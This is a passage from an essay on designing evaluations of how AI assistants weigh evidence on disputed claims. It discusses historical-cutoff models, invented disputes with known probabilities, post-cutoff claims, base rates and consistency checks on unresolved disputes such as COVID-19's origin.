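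Such models are also much less capable. The 1913 model answered 43.3% of the questions correctly on a test of easy school science, compared with 77.4% for a smaller modern model. Some of that gap may come from the test's modern language and subject matter. *DatedGPT* (2026) provides twelve small models with more recent cutoffs, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2014 model's training text includes nothing about what happened in Flint in 2015. Experiments with these models would show how a small model evaluates evidence, but developers would still have to test whether their own assistants do the same.

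Fictional disputes avoid the problem of memory and work with any assistant, as the experiments with invented people and agencies did. They can also have a correct probability, in addition to an outcome. A tester could invent 1,000 roads, randomly choose 100 to have solvent in their wells, and generate rashes and test results using fixed probabilities. With the numbers from the earlier example, an assistant that sees the cluster of rashes and the one clean sample should put the probability of contamination at 18%. Comparing its answer with 18% gives the tester more information per dispute than comparing it with whether that one road was contaminated.

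When a test uses invented disputes, the tester has to decide how the invented world works. A tester who thinks officials usually hide problems will create a world in which they do, and an assistant that distrusts officials will then score well. Publishing the probabilities built into the world lets others challenge them, and running the test with several sets of probabilities would show how much the results depend on them. Invented disputes also can't test an assistant's knowledge of real institutions, and models may answer more carefully if they recognise that a case is artificial.

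A third option is to test the assistant on real claims that are newer than the model's training data. Guo and colleagues did this with 40 true and 240 false claims about events after October 2023. Without any lesson, GPT-4o-mini rated true claims 1.27 points higher than false claims on topics it had general knowledge of, but only 0.28 points higher than false claims for which it reported having no reliable factual basis. A test that used only familiar topics would therefore have overestimated the model's ability to judge claims about unfamiliar ones.

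New claims don't stay new for long, because the next model may learn the answers in training and a web search may find them sooner. The tester would have to turn off search or supply a fixed set of documents. Using new claims also favours disputes that are settled quickly, unlike the one over Horizon. A tester could record an assistant's answers on open disputes today and score them once the disputes are settled, but by then the developer may have retired the model.

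### Choosing cases and handling open disputes

Whoever selects the disputes also decides which side counts as having been right. One tester might list the ME/CFS patients as vindicated and another might list them as refuted. Narrower claims, such as "the investigators changed their thresholds for recovery", remove much of this disagreement. If people with different sympathies still disagree about an outcome, the tester can publish the scores calculated under each view.

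Choosing famous cases would introduce survivorship bias. A better test would start from a register, such as every complaint about private wells that a state received in one year, and have all the wells tested. This would be expensive, but it would include forgotten complaints and provide a base rate. If the tester instead chose equal numbers of vindicated and refuted claims, a developer could improve an assistant's score by making it more often give claims a 50% chance of being true, even if only 2% of real claims were true. Weighting each kind of claim by its real-world frequency would correct this, provided the tester knew the base rate.

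Some disputes, such as the origin of COVID-19, may never be resolved. Leaving them all out would make the test easier than real life and would exclude communities whose records have disappeared. Testers could score answers against experts' opinions instead of an outcome, but the score would then measure agreement with experts, which is a form of acceptance.

The tester can still check whether an assistant reasons consistently about an open dispute, such as how the COVID-19 pandemic began. The assistant's probabilities for natural spread and a laboratory accident shouldn't add up to more than 100%. They shouldn't change when the same documents arrive in a different order or when a newspaper reprints one of them. If the tester adds an invented report that an animal at the Wuhan market was infected before the first human cases, the probability of natural spread should rise. An assistant could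 pass all these checks and still be wrong about the pandemic's origin, but if it failed them, its answers would depend on something other than the evidence.
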